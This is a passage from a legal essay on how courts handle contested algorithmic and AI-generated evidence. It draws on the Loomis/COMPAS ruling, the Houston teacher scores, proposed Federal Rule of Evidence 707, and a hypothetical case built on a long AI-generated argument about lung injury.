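American federal courts may instead get a rule about reliability. A committee of the federal judiciary put proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 out for comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The rule would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. If the evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person, it would have to pass the reliability test that judges already apply to experts. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule is not in force as of October 2026, and under the usual timetable it could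 not take effect before December 2027.

Loomis could not have used such a rule, because the rules of evidence did not apply at his sentencing. In Marsh's trial, it would cover the airflow simulations but perhaps not the 4,200 steps, because an advocate's arguments are not evidence. This distinction works for human lawyers, who mostly draw conclusions that a juror could draw. But an AI advocate that infers from tissue samples how particles scar a lung is doing an expert witness's work. A court could require any step that needs expertise to pass the test for expert evidence, even if the advocate presents it as argument. Marsh would then have to show that the method is reliable.

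### Secrecy, complexity and the means to reply

Most of these rulings are about secrecy. Courts can now order disclosure to the person affected, examine the secret material themselves, or forbid anyone to act on the output. Secrecy often hides something that people could have understood. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests did as well as COMPAS. If Northpointe had published its weights, Loomis's lawyer could probably have learned in an afternoon what to object to.

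A system can be too complex to understand even when nothing about it is secret, a problem Danaher calls opacity. The Luxembourg court addressed this by demanding a simple explanation, which helps only if a simple explanation can also be accurate. Smith mentioned the many layers of calculation behind the Houston scores, but he attributed the teachers' inability to verify them to missing data and code. None of these courts had to consider a system that was fully disclosed but that no expert could understand. Marsh's argument is like that, so an order for disclosure would not help Ostrey.

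A person may also have a clear explanation but no means to use it. The cases of Steel and Morris and of Glen Ake deal with this more directly than the algorithm cases do. Many people who challenged algorithms had help. The Houston teachers had a union, and campaign groups brought the SyRI case. Few people would persist as long as CK did. She won her point in an Austrian court in 2019, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the decision, and she was still in litigation in 2025 over a contract costing €10 a month.

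### Whether contesting can replace understanding

People can often challenge a result they don't understand. The air traffic controllers did not need to know any chemistry, because a second laboratory's test would have been enough. A Houston teacher who found that half the pupils on her list had never been in her class could have shown her score was wrong without learning any statistics. A challenger needs to find only one serious mistake, whereas understanding a result requires following all of it.

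But the tribunal has to be able to recognise a successful challenge. Anyone can see that a positive and a negative test of the same sample conflict, whereas Marsh's judge could not tell whether Ostrey's objection to step 2,907 was sound. A right to contest can therefore make up for the losing party's failure to understand, and perhaps the public's, but it can make up for the tribunal's only when the dispute comes down to something the tribunal can check.

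To use the right in practice, a challenger must first know that there is something to challenge, and people with a SyRI report often did not. She needs access to the facts about her and to the method, and in a system like Houston's, to other people's data too. She also needs a way to test the result, such as rerunning the program with one fact changed, and an expert who can tell her what to try.

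Finally, somebody must be able to reverse the decision. The Houston school district argued that its hearing officers could disregard a low score, but Smith did not believe it, given the district's goal of getting rid of 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Wisconsin's corrections department, by contrast, expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases.

However, a reviewer who overturns some decisions does not necessarily improve the results. Suppose a system gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90% of cases and a reviewer reverses 10% of its answers. If she reverses exactly the incorrect answers, every decision ends up right. If she chooses at random, only 82% do (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which is worse than no review. Marsh's judge could not tell when to use her power to reject the argument.

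### An open argument compared with a hidden score

Ostrey was treated better than Loomis in several ways. Its advocate could challenge any step of the argument, and Marsh's advocate had to answer in front of the judge. The argument was also about the particular coating and lungs in the case, whereas COMPAS compares a defendant with a group. All 4,200 steps are on record, so a scientist who learns more about the coating in 2040 could still show where the argument failed. Nobody could do that for Loomis's score unless Northpointe released its method.

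One advantage of the hidden score is that the program has rated many thousands of people, so researchers can check which of them the police later arrested again. New York State did this and concluded that the main scale was accurate enough. Journalists at ProPublica analysed about 10,000 defendants in a Florida county and reported that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high-risk than white ones. Northpointe disputed this. Neither New York nor ProPublica needed the secret weights to test the scores, though arrest records are incomplete because the police do not catch everyone who reoffends.

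Outsiders could contest the practice of using COMPAS, even though Loomis could not contest his own score. Ostrey could contest everything in its own case, but nobody has a record of how often such arguments are right.

Under the limits in *Loomis*, Marsh would probably lose, because her judge gave no independent reasons for the finding on causation. But if independent reasons must be sufficient by themselves, the argument adds nothing. The Belgian rule on anonymous witnesses is more useful because it requires supporting evidence but doesn't require that evidence to prove the whole case. A positive tissue test might raise the chance that the coating was to blame from 20% to 45%, and a contest with a modest but measured record could then raise it above 50%.
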